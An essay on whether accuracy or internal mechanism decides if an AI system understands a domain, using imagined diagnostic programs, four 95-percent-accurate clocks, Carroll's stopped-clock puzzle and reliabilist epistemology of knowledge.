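# Can a System That Is Right Most of the Time Be Said to Understand Its Subject?

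## The question and the two criteria

People can disagree about whether a system understands a subject even when it answers nearly every question in that subject correctly. Some judge understanding by whether the answers are correct. Others also want to know how the system produced them internally. The disagreement now matters in practice because doctors, judges and teachers have to decide how far to trust what a program tells them.

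Suppose two programs take the same test of 1,000 medical cases, give identical answers, and get 950 right. One case concerns a woman thirty weeks pregnant with severe pain below her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and the question is which other symptom to ask about. Both programs answer "visual disturbances", and a doctor would agree. In the first program, the findings activated an internal representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and that representation activated others for the disorder's further symptoms. The second program has no representation of pre-eclampsia. It went directly from the words in the question to words that often follow them in medical writing. Do both programs understand the case, or only the first, or neither?

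The two programs are imaginary, but the question about the pregnant woman comes from an experiment. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) describes how Jack Lindsey and colleagues put this question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, and traced which of the model's internal features activated which. The model reached its answer through a feature representing pre-eclampsia. When the experimenters suppressed that feature, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis, biliary disorder (trouble with the gallbladder or bile ducts). The researchers traced a single inference, and could do so only approximately, so the result supports trust in this type of diagnosis but not in the model's medical answers generally. Still, it shows that people can sometimes investigate how a system reached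 its answer instead of only speculating.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that an automatic procedure adjusts using examples. It learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions, give answers of the kind people prefer and reason about a problem before responding (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. The 480 respondents were almost evenly split, with 51 percent agreeing that it could and 49 percent disagreeing.

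### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly, and the definition is incomplete until someone says which questions. A system's domain is the range of questions it is supposed to be able to answer, such as multiplication or the streets of a city. The question distribution is how often each question in the domain actually comes up. Accuracy is then a weighted sum over the domain:

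accuracy = Σ p(q) × c(q)

Here p(q) is the proportion of all questions asked that are question q, and c(q) is 1 if the system answers q correctly and 0 otherwise.

The same program can be more or less accurate depending on which problems it is given. For example, a program might multiply any two whole numbers below 100 correctly and get every other product wrong. It would be 95 percent accurate for a shopkeeper who multiplies only numbers below 100 in 95 percent of calculations, and 50 percent accurate for an engineer who needs larger numbers half the time. If both numbers were drawn at random from 0 to 999, it would be 1 percent accurate, because only 10,000 of the 1,000,000 possible pairs have both numbers below 100.

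So "95 percent accurate" is a fact about a system and a set of questions together. This is also true of published scores, because the people who compile a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with accepted answers) choose its question distribution, and a different choice can give a very different score. Mitchell and Krakauer mention a model whose near-human score on a test of argument comprehension fell to about the level of guessing after researchers altered the questions.

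Reliability is the tendency of a process to give correct answers in the situations it may meet, including new ones. A good record is evidence of reliability only to the extent that future questions resemble past ones in the respects that matter to the process. The shopkeeper's record with the multiplying program is excellent, but the engineer would be badly misled by relying on it.

### Slips, facts and experience

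Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A woman who understands multiplication works out 47 × 86, forgets to carry a 4, and writes 4,002 instead of 4,042. She sees the mistake as soon as someone points at the line. Her performance failed, but nobody would conclude that she had stopped understanding multiplication.

Something similar can happen in a machine. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Rai and colleagues on language models that made errors in balancing parentheses (closing every bracket they had opened). The models contained mechanisms that did this reliably, but unreliable ones overwhelmed them. When the researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 percent. The parallel with the woman is imperfect, since she can correct herself, whereas here somebody had to adjust the network. One might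 reasonably hesitate to call that an ability the system had. Still, the result shows that the low score was not proof that the models contained nothing that could do the task.

Understanding a subject also differs from knowing facts about it. A child can know that 7 × 8 is 56 because a teacher told her. If she understands multiplication, she can also explain why 8 × 7 must give the same product, and how much the product grows when the 8 becomes a 9. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find wide agreement among philosophers on roughly this point. Wittgenstein wrote of "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig of grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Someone who grasps these links can cope with new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different, which knowing separate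 facts does not allow.

Whether a system has conscious experience is a separate question, since one can ask whether a program understands arithmetic without taking a view on whether it is conscious. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) set consciousness aside in *Philosophy of understanding* because it does not connect easily to research on AI.

### What each criterion demands

On the accuracy criterion, understanding a domain means answering well enough across it. Potts and colleagues call the strong form of this view pragmatism. It holds that understanding consists in the ability to use language in the right way and requires no internal representations or computations. They credit its most succinct statement to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether a machine can think with a behavioural test. A more modest form leaves open what understanding is and holds only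 that good answers are all we can ask for. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) come close to it in *The Singleton Fallacy*, where they argue that if "real" understanding makes no difference to what a system does, it need not concern us.

Even the strong form requires more than a high score. A pragmatist has to be satisfied that a limited set of observations indicates a reliable disposition towards a much larger class of behaviour, and the test result is her evidence for that. Potts and colleagues also observe that when a system surpasses the estimated human score on a test of understanding, researchers generally respond that the test was flawed. The right set of behaviours may exist and just be hard to write down, or, as Potts and colleagues suggest, people may have had something internal in mind all along.

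On the mechanism criterion, a system understands a domain only if the right kind of internal process produces its answers. For Queloz and Beckmann, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from what they call sound circuitry. This consists of internal parts that correspond, and not by accident, to the things that matter in the domain and to how those things depend on one another. The case must activate these parts correctly, and the parts must control the output, though they need not be the same parts every time. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives a shorter definition, on which a system understands a domain if and only if it has a structure-sensitive mental model that helps it predict the domain's data and compress it into a shorter description. Accurate prediction and success on hard cases then count as indicators of understanding, because they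 are evidence that the system has such a model.

Queloz and Beckmann's main argument against relying on track records concerns a doctor who has consulted a program about a puzzling patient. She knows that the program scored 95 percent on a diagnostic benchmark, but a model that relies on superficial cues could have the same score. So she looks for its record on cases relevantly similar to this one. But which cases are relevantly similar depends on the causal structure of the disease, which is what she was hoping to learn from the program. They conclude that only something that persists inside the model from case to case can justify trusting it on a new one.

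This is a good argument for examining a system's mechanism, but it less clearly shows that understanding consists in having the right mechanism. A defender of the accuracy criterion can accept all of it and reply that the doctor cares about the mechanism because it tells her which answers to expect, and that she wanted correct answers across the domain from the start. The two sides disagree about a system that would answer every question correctly but by the wrong kind of process. Such a system understands by the accuracy criterion but not by the mechanism criterion, and the doctor's need for trustworthy answers no longer helps to decide between them.

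Some philosophers take a middle position, judging understanding by how the answers would change if the questions or the facts changed. Queloz and Beckmann associate this position with causal accounts of understanding, such as James Woodward's, which centre on grasping what would happen if things were different. If the question changes from 47 × 86 to 47 × 87, the answer should go up by exactly 47. If a treatment removed one cause of a disease, the predicted symptoms should change as the patient's would. This standard is stricter than requiring a good record, because it covers questions nobody has asked, but looser than the mechanism criterion, because any process that yields the right pattern of changes will do. Nobody can test every change, so in practice people infer the results of untested ones from a sample or from the mechanism.

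Other authors require both criteria. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) holds that a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the target and supports reliable prediction.

### Moore's three views

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, describes three views of understanding human language. The first, understanding as mapping, treats it as an absolute link between linguistic form and meaning, and people who hold this view often suppose that humans have special access to meaning. The second, understanding as reliability, depends on whether one agent can expect another to respond to stimuli in a certain way, regardless of internals. The third, understanding as representation, requires an agent that hears or reads something to reproduce an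 internal representation similar enough to the one intended, so a person who unthinkingly blurts out the right answer has not understood.

Moore concludes that reliability is necessary for understanding, that representation is sufficient, and that mapping is neither necessary nor sufficient. He grants that people can tell whether someone understands them without looking inside that person's head. When Alisha messages Bowen that she is unhappy and he asks why, she knows from his reply that he understood. But Moore thinks she can rely on his reply because she is right to assume that Bowen represents things much as she does, and he thinks nobody is entitled to assume the same about a chatbot.

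Moore does not mention one consequence of his verdict. If the right representation is enough for understanding, and understanding requires reliability, then any system with the right representation must be reliable. The parentheses experiment seems to be evidence against this, since those models contained a sound mechanism and still got nearly everything wrong. Moore could answer that he means a representation the agent actually reproduces in response to the stimulus, not one that is present in the network but has no effect. That would be close to Queloz and Beckmann's requirement that the sound parts control the output, but the two standards would still differ. Moore is explicitly concerned with human language understanding, so his standard is similarity to a person's representations, whereas sound circuitry has to match the domain and need not resemble a human mind.

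### Whether "understanding" names one thing

Sahlgren and Carlsson object to how people pose the question. What they call the singleton fallacy is the assumption that language, meaning and understanding are each a single uniform phenomenon, which language models either have or lack. In their example, a person carrying a heavy load walks up to a door and calls out "door!" Someone who replies "yes, it is" understands the word but misses the request, while someone who takes the load from her misreads what she literally wanted but still does something suitable. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish several kinds of understanding: structural (using the word coherently in sentences), referential (picking out the door), social (seeing what the speaker wants) and possibly performative (being able to do the thing mentioned). A system might have one of these without the others, and each comes in degrees.

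Keller and Eisenmann are right that asking only "does it understand?" invites people to talk past each other. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 article by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, proposes treating understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and specifying the system, the target and the relation. Keller and Eisenmann take from the same article a division between ability-based accounts, which judge understanding by behaviour and success on benchmarks, and model-based accounts, which judge it by internal representations. A machine may understand on the first kind of account but not on the second.

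Sahlgren and Carlsson go further and conclude that for most practical purposes the question of "true" understanding is redundant. That does not follow from there being several kinds of understanding, because the two criteria can still lead to different answers once we specify the kind and what is being understood. Both diagnostic programs can write coherently about pregnancy and neither can examine a patient, but people who agree on this may still disagree about whether the program with no representation of pre-eclampsia understands the diagnosis it helped make.

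## A clock that is right 95 percent of the time

The two diagnostic programs both scored 95 percent but worked differently inside. That difference is easier to study in a clock than in medicine, because a clock answers only one question and most people know roughly how one works. At least four very different clocks could show the right time on 95 percent of the occasions when their owner looks at them. In this thought experiment, each clock has a 24-hour digital display, and a reading counts as right only if it is correct to the minute.

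### Four clocks with the same score

One clock keeps perfect time but has a faulty display, which shows some other time at random on 5 percent of glances. The owner can be 95 percent sure of the time from a single reading, and more sure if she already knows roughly what time it is. Suppose she knows it is between two and three in the afternoon. Only about 4 percent of the random errors fall within that hour, so a reading of 14:20 is about 99.8 percent likely to be right, and a reading of 03:17 must be wrong.

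She can also look again. If the errors are independent, so that one bad reading makes another a moment later neither more nor less likely, she can take three quick readings and believe any time that appears at least twice. The chance that two or more of them are right is

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.8574 + 0.1354 = 0.9928

or about 99.3 percent. Here 0.8574 is the chance that all three are right, and 0.1354 is the chance that exactly two are. With five readings, the chance of a correct majority is 99.9 percent. When the method fails it usually does no harm, because two random errors hardly ever match. The owner sees three different times and knows that she has to look again. Only about once in 190,000 attempts will the same wrong time turn up twice. Nor does it matter when she looks. If she starts working nights and checks the clock at four in the morning, it will be right on 95 percent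 of those glances too.

Now suppose that the clock runs perfectly except in the early afternoon. At 13:00 its display sticks at 12:59 until 14:12, when it jumps to the right time. It is wrong for 72 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so an owner who looks equally often at all hours finds it right 95 percent of the time. If she always takes three quick readings and goes with the majority, she is still right 95 percent of the time, because three readings at 13:30, for example, are all 12:59.

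An owner who knew about the fault would do much better. Any reading except 12:59 is certain to be right. The reading 12:59 is right for one minute a day and wrong for 72, so it is right about 1.4 percent of the time. The 95 percent is an average over the day, not the accuracy of any single reading. It also depends on her routine. If she takes a new job and half her glances fall in the lunch break, when the display is stuck, the clock will be right only half the time. If she sleeps through the early afternoon, it will never be wrong when she looks. In the formula for accuracy, a change in her routine changes only p(q), while c(q) stays the same for every minute of the day.

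A clock that stopped at 08:00 years ago can also score 95 percent, if its owner nearly always looks at it when the eight o'clock news comes on the radio. She can infer nothing from the reading, because the display would show 08:00 whatever the time was. Her habit makes it 95 percent likely to be eight o'clock when she looks, and reading the display doesn't change that probability. The score depends entirely on when she looks, so if she began looking equally often at every minute of the day, it would fall to 1 in 1,440, or about 0.07 percent.

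Stopped clocks have stood for accidental correctness for three centuries. The earliest example in Word Histories' *even a stopped clock is right twice a day* (2021) is an essay by Joseph Addison in *The Spectator* of 28 July 1711. Bertrand Russell later used a stopped clock to ask whether someone who happens to look at it at the right moment knows the time.

The last clock goes blank whenever it would otherwise be wrong. If a blank counts as a failure, this clock also scores 95 percent. Its owner finds it blank once in twenty glances, but she can trust any time it shows. If the blanks come at random, she will have the time within two glances on 99.75 percent of occasions. If they always come in the same 72 minutes of the day, and her new lunch break falls then, the clock will be much less convenient but will still never show the wrong time. Examiners also have to decide whether a blank should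 count as heavily as a mistake when a candidate writes "I don't know".

To go blank at the right moments, a clock must detect its own errors, for example by comparing several timekeepers. TigerBeetle's *Three Clocks are Better than One* describes how the company's database software does this for a group of connected computers. The software estimates how far the machines' clocks differ, then uses Marzullo's algorithm to find the smallest interval of time consistent with the largest number of clocks. A clock with several timekeepers could similarly go blank whenever too few of them agreed. That would catch any fault confined to one timekeeper, but if they all lost a minute together, they would still agree and the display would stay lit. So a clock that always goes blank when it would be wrong is an idealisation, and a real one would catch only some kinds of error.

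### Random and systematic error

The clock with the faulty display makes random errors. The clock that freezes makes systematic ones, which recur whenever the same conditions do. People who measure time for a living keep the two apart. *Clock Quality*, a page of documentation on the protocol that computers use to set their clocks over a network, defines precision as the random uncertainty of a measured value, and accuracy as how closely a measurement agrees with the true value. ("Accuracy" in that sense is about the size of an error, and has nothing to do with the share of questions answered correctly.)

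Averaging reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose a clock is ten minutes slow and its readings also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of 100 readings, corrected for the time between them, has a standard deviation of 0.2 minutes but is still ten minutes slow. An owner who judged the clock by how well its readings agreed would become more and more confident of the wrong time.

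A systematic fault can also lie entirely in the future. *What Kind of Clock Is an LLM?* (2026) mentions a real example in passing. Many operating systems count seconds from the start of 1970 and store the count as a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. A second later, a typical unrepaired machine will show a date in December 1901. Its owner could have checked the clock every day for decades without finding an error, but a programmer who reads the code can name the second at which it will fail. Setting the clock forward to 2038 would also reveal the fault, but a tester would have little reason to pick that date unless she already knew how the machine stores the time. Queloz and Beckmann's doctor was in much the same position, since she could not tell which past cases were relevant to her patient without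 knowing something about the disease.

### Lewis Carroll's two clocks

Around 1850 Lewis Carroll wrote a puzzle about clocks for *The Rectory Umbrella*, a magazine he made for his brothers and sisters. According to *A clock that stands still is sure to point right*, a message to a mailing list about language, the puzzle reached a wide public in *The Strand Magazine* in December 1898. Collingwood reprinted the original wording the next year in *The Lewis Carroll Picture Book*.

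In a puzzle later printed as *The Two Clocks*, Carroll asks which is better, a clock that is right once a year or one that is right twice a day. The reader chooses the second. Carroll then offers a stopped clock and one that loses a minute a day, and the reader prefers the one that loses time. But that clock must lose twelve hours, or 720 minutes, before it is right again, which takes 720 days, or about two years. By choosing it over the stopped clock, which is right twice a day, the reader contradicts his first answer.

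Carroll imagines a reader asking what use it is that a stopped clock is right twice a day if he can't tell when. Carroll replies that if the clock points to eight, it is right at eight o'clock. When the reader asks how he will know that it is eight o'clock, Carroll tells him to keep his eye on the clock, and the very moment it is right, it will be eight. Carroll is joking, since the reader can follow this rule only if he already knows the time.

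A later version makes the ranking look even worse. Cut the Knot's *Clock never showing right time might be preferable* repeats a story from the mathematician Howard Eves about a Dutch professor who asks a computer to choose between a stopped watch and one that loses a second a day. The computer recommends the stopped watch, because the slow one is right only once every 120 years. (Losing twelve hours at that rate takes 43,200 days, or a little over 118 years.) So as a watchmaker reduces the time a slow watch loses each day, the watch is exactly right less often, until it loses no time and is always right.

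One problem is that Carroll counts how often each clock is right and ignores how long it stays right. A stopped clock with a 12-hour dial shows the right minute for two minutes a day, which is 1/720 of the time. The losing clock is exactly right only once in 720 days, but it shows the right minute for about half of the day before and half of the day after that moment, which adds up to one day in 720. If nobody resets the clocks and someone looks at them at random times, each is right on 0.14 percent of glances, so accuracy as a share of correct answers favours neither clock.

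Counting exact hits also treats an error of one minute as no better than an error of six hours. Scoring by the size of the error corrects this, but over the full 720 days the two clocks still come out equal. The losing clock's error grows from zero to six hours, the largest possible on a 12-hour dial, and then shrinks back to zero, so it averages three hours, the same as the stopped clock's. If the owner sets both clocks on the first of every month, however, the losing clock will be out by an average of about 15 minutes over a 30-day month, while the stopped clock will still be out by an average of three hours.

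In *stopped clock is never right*, the computer scientist Stepney (2012) explains why setting helps one clock and not the other. She treats a clock as a simple computer. Someone sets it, it runs, and someone reads the display, which may take some interpretation. At a 1999 conference in Toulouse, she had a watch that she could not change from British time. Read in the usual way, it was always wrong, but she always got the right time by adding an hour. The same method works for Carroll's losing clock, whose owner can add a minute for each day since she set it. It does not work for a stopped clock, because the display does not change with the time and any correction would have to come from another clock. Stepney concludes that a stopped clock is never right, even when its hands happen to be in the correct position. That is an unusual use of "right", but it fits what the reader in Carroll's puzzle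 wanted, since he preferred the losing clock because he could find out the time from it.

Average error does not fully separate the four 95 percent clocks either. Over a whole day, the clock that freezes is wrong by an average of 1.8 minutes, since its error is usually zero and never exceeds 72 minutes. The clock with the faulty display has an average error of 18 minutes, because its rare mistakes can be up to twelve hours out. The stopped clock also averages 18 minutes if its owner's few glances at times other than eight o'clock are spread over the day. The last two clocks therefore match in both accuracy and average error, even though one keeps perfect time behind its bad display and the other does not run. Telling them apart requires checking how their readings vary with the time.

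### Usefulness

In *Are LLMs 'useful'?*, a blog post about large language models, Azhdarchid goes through a similar series of clocks. One is right 50 percent of the time and otherwise shows 5:04. Azhdarchid argues that it is useful because the owner can keep looking until it shows something else. Another is right 50 percent of the time and otherwise shows a random time. Azhdarchid argues that this one is useful too, because the owner can take ten or twenty readings and see which match. At least two of ten such readings will be right in 98.9 percent of cases, so a patient owner can do better with this clock than with the one that freezes every afternoon, although the random one is right far less often.

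Azhdarchid then describes a clock that is right 80 percent of the time and otherwise runs unpredictably fast or slow. It is nearly good enough, since people seldom need the time to the minute. The last clock in the series, run by a malicious demon, is also right about 80 percent of the time, but its errors are almost always plausible and sometimes large, and the odds change with the circumstances. Azhdarchid concludes that this clock gives no actual information about the time, though its owner could easily go on acting as if it did. That goes a little too far, because a reading that is usually right carries some information. An owner who kept a log could estimate how much, but she could not rely on the estimate because the demon might behave differently tomorrow.

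This argument is about usefulness, which depends on the job. *Broken Clocks and Generative Models*, a blog post by the company Galois about trust in language models, observes that a broken clock is right twice a day and is a good paperweight almost all the time. A working clock is more useful than most physicists to someone who wants to know the time, but nobody concludes that the clock understands time better.

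### A perfect clock

Suppose an engineer replaces the faulty display, so that the clock is now right every time someone checks it. It still does not understand time, and nobody would think that any other repair that made it fully accurate had given it that understanding. So the clock's 5 percent error rate cannot be why it lacked understanding.

This counts against two common ways of arguing about machines. One is to treat a system's mistakes as proof that it does not understand. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds* objects to this in work by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, who take failures on reasoning tasks as evidence that language models lack the ability in question, because people make mistakes in every kind of reasoning and still have the abilities. That is convincing for occasional failures, but less so for a task at which a system fails nearly every time. The other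 way is to assume that a good enough score would settle the matter. In *Are better models better?*, Evans holds that language models approximate answers and do not know or understand them, and he raises the possibility that they will never be right every time but will come to be right 99.99 percent of the time. If the case of the clock is a fair guide, people could still disagree then about whether the models understand.

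A defender of the accuracy criterion can answer that the clock has passed a test with only one question. Understanding time means being able to answer many connected questions, such as how long a journey takes if a train leaves at 09:50 and arrives at 10:15, or how long last night lasted if the clocks went forward. Another of Carroll's childhood puzzles, reprinted by Collingwood, shows how far the subject extends. Someone leaves London on Tuesday morning and travels west with the sun, asking people along the way what morning it is. They keep answering "Tuesday", but when she gets back to London 24 hours later it is Wednesday. Where did the day change its name? Carroll reasons that either there is no distinction between one day and the next, or there must be a line where the date changes. Perfect clocks along the route would show the right local time at every step, but the traveller still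 wouldn't know where the date changed.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this reply by distinguishing concepts from facts, much like distinguishing an understanding of multiplication from the knowledge that 7 × 8 is 56. A concept, such as the haiku, is a set of rules that describe objects, whereas a single fact, such as Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809, comes with no general rules. Someone can show that she understands a concept in an enormous number of ways, such as defining it or producing new examples. The current time is more like Lincoln's birth year, except that it changes every minute.

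When a person answers one question correctly, that is often good evidence that they can answer related ones. An adult who can read a clock can nearly always work out the length of a train journey too, because people tend to learn these things together. But the inference can fail. Studdiford and Lupyan, in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, ask how anyone can tell whether a person's correct answer reflects understanding or only surface-level associations. Cognitive scientists have devised tests to tell the difference, such as Winograd schemas, in which the reader must use the situation described to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," for example, the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Language models now succeed at some of these tests, so either the models have some grasp of the situations or the tests show less about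 people than their designers supposed.

Does the appeal to many connected questions rescue the accuracy criterion, or is it an admission that accuracy is not enough? It does rule out the clock as a counterexample, because the criterion was always about answering well across a domain, and "What time is it now?" is a very small part of the domain of time. A clock would fail almost every question in a proper test.

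The difficulty is in the word "connected". Suppose someone puts a clock, a calendar, a stopwatch and a time-zone converter in a box, and keeps adding devices until the box answers every test question correctly. Many people would still hesitate to say the box understands time. If they hesitate because each device works on its own and nothing in the box relates one answer to another, they are objecting to how the box produces its answers. A defender who agrees with them has accepted the mechanism criterion.

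A better reply for the defender is that the connections should show up in the answers. If someone tells the box that the clocks went forward last night, its answers about the length of the night, the hour in New York and the time until lunch should all change correctly. A box of separate devices would probably get some of these wrong, because someone would have to adjust each device. "Connected" then describes a pattern in the answers, which people can check without opening the box. This is close to the middle position, which judges understanding by how answers change when the facts do. The defender concedes nothing as long as she will credit with understanding any system that shows the whole pattern, even one that only looks up stored answers.

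She does have to give up the idea that a single percentage measures the pattern. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time on each of ten connected questions about a journey. If its errors are independent, it answers all ten correctly for 60 percent of journeys. If the errors always occur together, the figure is 95 percent, and if no two occur on the same journey, it is 50 percent.

A more direct test is to check a system's answers against one another. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post about the Potemkin study, describes two such checks. The researchers asked a model for examples of a concept and then asked it whether each one was an example. They also had a model write questions with correct answers and then grade those answers, to see how often it disagreed with itself. The post accepts the study as some evidence that language models generalise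 badly, but expresses regret that the researchers did not run the tests on people. That is a serious gap, because people contradict themselves too, and without a human rate for comparison it is hard to know how much inconsistency is compatible with understanding.

Some philosophers would say that breadth is irrelevant. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* distinguishes producing correct output from having states that are correct or incorrect for the system itself. A slow clock may make its owner miss a train, but nothing has gone wrong for the clock. This objection would apply equally to a machine that could answer every question about time, and perhaps to one with exactly the right internal model. On this view, understanding therefore requires something beyond both accuracy and mechanism, and it is hard to see what test could show that a machine had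 it.

### Where a language model differs from a clock

A language model can answer related questions about time, including ones about time zones and train journeys, so the reason for denying that a clock understands time does not apply to the model. Whether the model understands time then depends on how consistent its answers are with one another, or on what produces them.

A language model's errors are also harder to sort than a clock's. Models usually choose each piece of text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes some mistakes, but others come from the model's training and recur however often one asks. Suppose a model is always wrong on 4 percent of questions and makes a random slip 1 percent of the time on the rest. Its score is about 95 percent. Taking the majority of three answers raises it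 to just under 96 percent, and more repetition can't raise it past 96. A user who sees the same answer three times may have ruled out a slip, but she has learned little about whether this is one of the questions the model always gets wrong.

She could open a clock's case to see how it works. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly explains why it is hard to do the same with a language model, using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description: the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Textbooks describe all three for clocks. Kelly argues that researchers understand the machinery of language models well and can describe their task reasonably accurately as "pattern matching", but still know little about the procedures in between, which determine what kind of system a model is.

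Grzankowski (2024) thinks anyone interested in a model's intelligence ought to look at its inner workings. He criticises a long study of GPT by engineers at Microsoft for judging the model from the outside, a method he calls "Black-box Interpretability". He recommends mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's activity and numerical settings to find out what it represents and which algorithms it runs. The four clocks partly support him, since they get identical scores with different workings. But an owner could also tell them apart without opening them, by looking several times in a row and at different hours, and noticing when the display was blank. The clocks therefore count against relying on a single score. To show that outside testing can never be enough, Grzankowski would need two systems that gave the same answers to every question, whenever and however often anyone asked,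 even though only one of them understood.

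## A stopped clock read at the right moment

A score covers many answers, but someone who consults a clock or a program usually has to decide whether to believe one of them. Bertrand Russell describes such a case in *Human Knowledge* (1948), in a passage reprinted in OpenStax's textbook chapter *Knowledge*. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is going, and he happens to look at the moment when it is right. Russell concludes that the man acquires a true belief about the time of day but not knowledge.

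Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued against defining knowledge as justified true belief. In one of his counterexamples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it. Russell's man is in the same position if the clock had kept good time for years before it stopped. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for a better definition to British discussions of the 1940s and 1950s, including Russell's, though philosophers usually date it from Gettier's paper.

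### Reliable processes and safe beliefs

Gilbert Harman suggested that a belief is knowledge only if the believer did not infer it from anything false. This condition rules out Smith's belief as knowledge, because he relied on the false premise that Jones would get the job. It also rules out the belief of Russell's man, who assumed that the clock was running. But it does not rule out the belief of Henry, who is driving through farmland where a film crew has put up fake barn fronts. He points at the only real barn and thinks "That is a barn." As OpenStax explains, he has not reasoned from a false premise, yet he could easily have pointed at a fake.

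Alvin Goldman changed the account of justification instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out the argument of his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" Suppose a further claim follows logically from one of Arthur's justified beliefs, but he believes that claim only because he hopes it is true. His new belief is unjustified, even though he had a good argument available, because the argument played no part in causing it. So justification depends on what causes a belief. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not, and Goldman's explanation is that the first three produce mostly true beliefs. On his view, called process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields a high enough proportion of true beliefs. He left the proportion vague, but it must be well over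 50 percent and can be less than 100.

This kind of reliabilism does not yet explain what Russell's man lacks. Reading a clock is a reliable way to tell the time, so his belief could be both justified and true.

The safety condition, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended in different versions, requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Russell's man fails it because, if he had looked a minute later, he would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

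The condition needs careful wording, as a case with another clock shows. *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (Williams 2018) discusses a case that Williams and Neil Sinhababu devised against Robert Nozick's related condition, that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. In a simple version, a clock runs backwards at normal speed, and someone looks at it just as it passes the right time, 4:30. If she had looked a minute later, it would have shown 4:29, so she would not have believed it was 4:30. Her belief passes Nozick's test and could not easily have been false, but she was still lucky. We can rule out such luck by asking whether her method could easily have given her any false belief about the time. Arithmetic needs this wider question too. A wild guess that 7 × 8 is 56 could not have been false, because 7 × 8 must be 56, but guessing could easily have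 produced a wrong answer.

No definition of knowledge has won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Reliability and safety are still useful for judging single answers, even if neither completes a definition of knowledge.

### The four clocks, one reading at a time

Of the four 95 percent clocks, the one that goes blank whenever it would be wrong does best on these tests, because every belief its owner gets from it is true and she could not easily have got a false one.

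The clock with the random display fault is right on 95 percent of glances, which is probably reliable enough for Goldman. Whether a correct reading of 14:20 is safe depends on how the safety condition is worded. At 14:21 the fault would show 14:20 only about once in 29,000 glances, so the owner could not easily have believed falsely that it was 14:20. But she had a 1 in 20 chance of reading some false time, and the safety condition does not specify whether that counts as "easily".

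The clock that sticks at 12:59 every afternoon gives a safe reading at 16:00, when it is right and has been running normally for well over an hour. Its reading at 12:59 is also right but unsafe, because a minute later the clock would still have shown 12:59 and been wrong, as in Russell's example.

The owner of the clock that stopped at 08:00 is harder to judge. If she looks at it because the eight o'clock news has just begun on the radio, her belief that it is eight is reliable and safe, but only because of the radio. Similarly, a doctor who consults a program only about cases she could almost settle herself may form very reliable beliefs, mainly because of the cases she chooses.

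### The generality problem

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) argues that process reliabilism does not settle whether any belief is justified until someone specifies the process that produced it. In the paper's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and these events belong to an unlimited number of types. Smith is using vision, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window glass). Identifying trees by leaf shape is very reliable, but trying to identify them behind solid obstructions usually fails.

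Russell's example of a man who reads a stopped clock at the right moment raises the same difficulty. We can describe his method as reading a clock, which usually gives the right time, or as reading a stopped clock, which gives the right time for only two minutes a day.

Choosing the type that gives the verdict we already favour would explain nothing. Conee and Feldman compare it to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and explaining suitability only by listing the winners. They want a principled rule that gives plausible verdicts without relying on some other theory of justification. They call the prospects of finding one "worse than bleak".

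A 95 percent score is hard to apply to a single case, partly because the figure changes with the group of cases counted. Suppose a program diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly. It gets 891 of the 900 common cases right but only 59 of the 100 rare ones. Twenty of the patients with rare disorders are pregnant, and it is right about 18 of them. For a pregnant woman with a rare disorder, the program's reliability could then be put at 95 percent, based on all patients, 59 percent, based on rare disorders, or 90 percent, based on rare disorders in pregnancy. The last group matches her most closely, but it has only 20 cases, and two more mistakes would have reduced the figure to 80 percent. If the group shrinks to her case alone, the figure has to be 100 or 0 percent, and calling the program reliable means only that its answer is right.

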